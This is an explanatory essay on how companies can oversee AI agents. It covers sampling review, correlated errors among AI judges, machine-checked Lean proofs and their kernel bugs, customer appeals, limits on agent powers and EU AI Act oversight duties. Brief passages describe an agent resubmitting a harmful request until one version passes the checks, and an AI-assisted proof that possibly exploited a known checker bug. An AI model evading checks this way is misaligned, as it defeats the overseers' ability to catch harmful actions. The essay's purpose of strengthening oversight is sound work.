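If the company accepts small mistakes in 1 percent of changes, halting after a single error would stop the agents almost every other day, and managers would soon look for a way around the rule. A threshold of three errors would cause a needless halt about once every 47 working days and still have a 92 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent error rate within three days. A single serious error, such as a bill sent to the wrong person, should stop the agents.

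### Where sampling fails

Sampling offers very little protection against a rare disaster. Suppose one of the day's 1,910 ordinary changes would erase the billing records. It has a 3 percent chance of being sampled, and even then the reviewer would see it only after it had taken effect. The company has to either block agents from erasing these records or hold every request to do so for approval.

Evasion is another problem, because the formula assumes nobody can influence which items reviewers see. DocX hid its signing methods from visitors, and an employee accused Ocwen's internal testers of not choosing loans at random. Someone outside the department should draw the sample, and only after the agents have finished the work.

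An agent can also get past a good check by trying repeatedly. If each harmful request has an independent 1 percent chance of passing all the checks, an agent that submits 100 versions has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. The company should therefore limit the number of attempts and give the task to a person once the agent reaches the limit.

### Independent checks and AI reviewers

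If two independent checks each catch 90 percent of errors, together they miss 1 percent. If the second check merely copies the first, they miss 10 percent. Most real pairs fall somewhere in between. When each check misses a share *m* of the errors, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, both miss

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

A correlation of zero means the misses are independent, and a correlation of one means both checks miss exactly the same errors.

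Independence matters when companies use one AI model to review another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested AI judges that choose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small models had an average error correlation of 0.21. A group of *n* judges with average error correlation *r* is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, so these ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges.

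More capable models shared more of their errors. One model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI chose correctly about 92 percent of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote among the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than a single judge. If two reviewers of an agent's actions each caught 90 percent of errors and had the same correlation, about 6 percent of errors would get past both, compared with 1 percent if the reviewers were independent.

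Using another company's model as the second reviewer may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors. But Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between top models from different companies (0.42) as among Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable, so the problem may get worse.

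Using a different type of model isn't a dependable solution either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialized decision models with general language models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one specialized model's confident errors.

Adding weaker models can make a group of judges more independent but less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the group went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time on the main test, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models, but it did better on a safety test, at 71.3 percent against 68 percent. They advise testing a group of judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, much like seeding errors for human reviewers.

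Basing each check on different evidence is a more direct way to make the checks independent. The electricity company could have software recalculate each bill from the meter data while a person reads the customer's messages without seeing the software's result. This costs more than having a second model reread the agent's explanation, so it makes most sense for disconnections. Both checks could still miss a fault in the meter.

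### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematicians now sometimes rely on a machine to check every step of an argument. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is checked exhaustively, usually with software, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, a small program, checks them.

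On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it contained 17 million lines of Lean code. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. At 500 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for Bun, reading the code would take one person about 17 years of full-time work.

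Lean's users certified the proof the next day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they established:

- The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted it for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The code proves exactly that statement, according to two independent tools.
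- The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages.

People therefore concentrated on the statement, which is much shorter than the proof, and left the steps to the machines. The statement still needs a careful reader. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number. Buzzard also examined 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code with a paper might easily have assumed so.

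The checkers themselves can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple sequence of numbers. Both the kernel of Lean, a system for checking proofs, and an independent checker called nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the failure to two unrelated bugs. The kernel never inspected the place that contained the invalid expression, and an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the expression's form. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because it had copied that part of it. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug.

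In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search with a specialized AI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. Nanoda's developers had also fixed a bug in nanoda before anyone reported the one in the kernel. Independent checkers are therefore useful if people keep them up to date and don't copy one from another.

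Lean has since added more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, assuming that the set theory behind it is. Claude wrote con-leche under heavy human supervision and also helped find the Riemann proof, so the two might share errors. But Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, and nanoda, a checker by the programmer Chris Bailey, also accepted the Riemann proof.

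Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a good example of an honest attestation. He lists each check he ran on the proof, with its result, and notes that his computers did not allow a security sandbox during one later run. He also wrote a 265-page guide to the ideas, which names 13 hypotheses that the guide itself does not prove.

A company can use software to check work only where it can state exactly what counts as correct. For example, software can confirm that an electricity bill equals usage multiplied by the tariff. But whether to disconnect a customer who has just lost a job depends on the company's policy and on facts that may not be in its system. Even for the bill, a person has to make sure the software is testing the right rule.

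### A way for customers to object

A customer may know something that the company's records don't show, for example that a meter reading belongs to a neighbor. The company should tell customers what it changed and why, and give them a free way to reach someone who can reverse the change. A disconnection should wait while the customer's challenge is open.

Most people will not object. If 1 percent of the electricity company's ordinary changes are wrong, that is about 19 errors a day, and at the 5 percent appeal rate that Cigna expected, about one of the affected customers will complain. Appeals are a poor way to protect the other 18, but they give the company about 20 confirmed errors a month. For each one, someone should look for similar cases among people who didn't complain. Some customers will appeal to delay paying a valid bill, so the company can set a deadline for evidence and let undisputed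 charges go ahead.

### More review, better software or fewer powers

One reason to strengthen human review is that only a person may know what the company or customer wants. The Python study also found that better feedback helps, but participants who received it still missed almost half of the hidden defects. Reviewing all 2,000 billing changes would also require 51 more employees.

Another approach is to have automated checks do most of the reviewing and people audit the checks. The best evidence for it is Anthropic's test, in which the automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the human testers did. For billing, software could check all 2,000 changes, and people could use the daily sample to see whether the software was still working. But the agent and its AI reviewer could miss the same errors, or the audit could turn into a check of written policies, as it partly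 did under the mortgage settlement.

The remaining approach is to limit what agents may do. An agent that cannot disconnect anyone will not do so by mistake, even if every reviewer is tired. In the example, taking disconnections and debt referrals away from the agents would free 900 minutes a day. The team could then sample 149 changes instead of 59, enough for a 95 percent chance of finding an error if 2 percent of changes are wrong. But employees would have to prepare the disconnections themselves, and several permitted actions can still add up to a forbidden one.

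The case for limits is strongest for rare and irreversible actions, because neither tired reviewers nor random sampling handles those well. Automated checks suit high-volume work with a definite right answer. Human review is most valuable for the few decisions that depend on judgment and for testing whether the automated checks work. A company that uses all three can ask much less of its reviewers.

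### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies and argues that they assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. A human oversight rule can therefore legitimize a flawed system, because an agency can point to the reviewer instead of showing that it should be using the algorithm at all. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green wants it to justify the algorithm and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and wants the public to review both.

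*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US government policy on AI.

Robo-signing supports much of Green's argument, because the signatures reassured judges about a process in which hardly anyone was checking. But the required affidavit gave Cox a sworn statement to test, and without it Stephan's methods might have stayed hidden longer. So even a weak requirement can be useful if it leaves evidence outsiders can examine.

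Seeded errors would provide some of the evidence Green asks for. An agency whose reviewers catch 14 percent of them should not be able to present human review as a safeguard. But a high catch rate would not answer the whole objection, because patients will still lose out if an insurer's list of approved treatments is wrong, even when reviewers apply it perfectly.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks at what happens to the reviewer after a failure. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives the example of airline pilots, who are legally responsible for a flight even though software controls almost everything the plane does.

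The foreclosure cases only partly fit this description, since most signers escaped punishment. The Taylor case fits it better, because the Third Circuit upheld sanctions against Doyle personally but not against Udren, the firm's owner. One reply to Elish is that reviewers who bear no responsibility have less reason to object. But responsibility should match what each person controls. A reviewer can answer for a false attestation, the manager who sets the workload can answer for how much time reviewers have, and the executive who introduces the agent can answer for what it is allowed to do.

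### What Article 14 requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

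The Act's *Article 26* also requires organizations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk. *Article 86* lets people affected by certain decisions ask for a clear explanation, which could help them challenge a mistake.

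These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028.

The requirements for authority and a means of stopping the system are close to the rules proposed here. The provision on "automation bias", people's tendency to rely too much on a system's output, is weaker. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, but in the Python study a similar warning did not stop participants from missing most of the hidden defects. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, and the logs in Article 26 come from the AI system, so they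 may not show what a person examined. Neither article limits caseload, though a regulator could reasonably read a limit into the words "effectively" and "necessary support".
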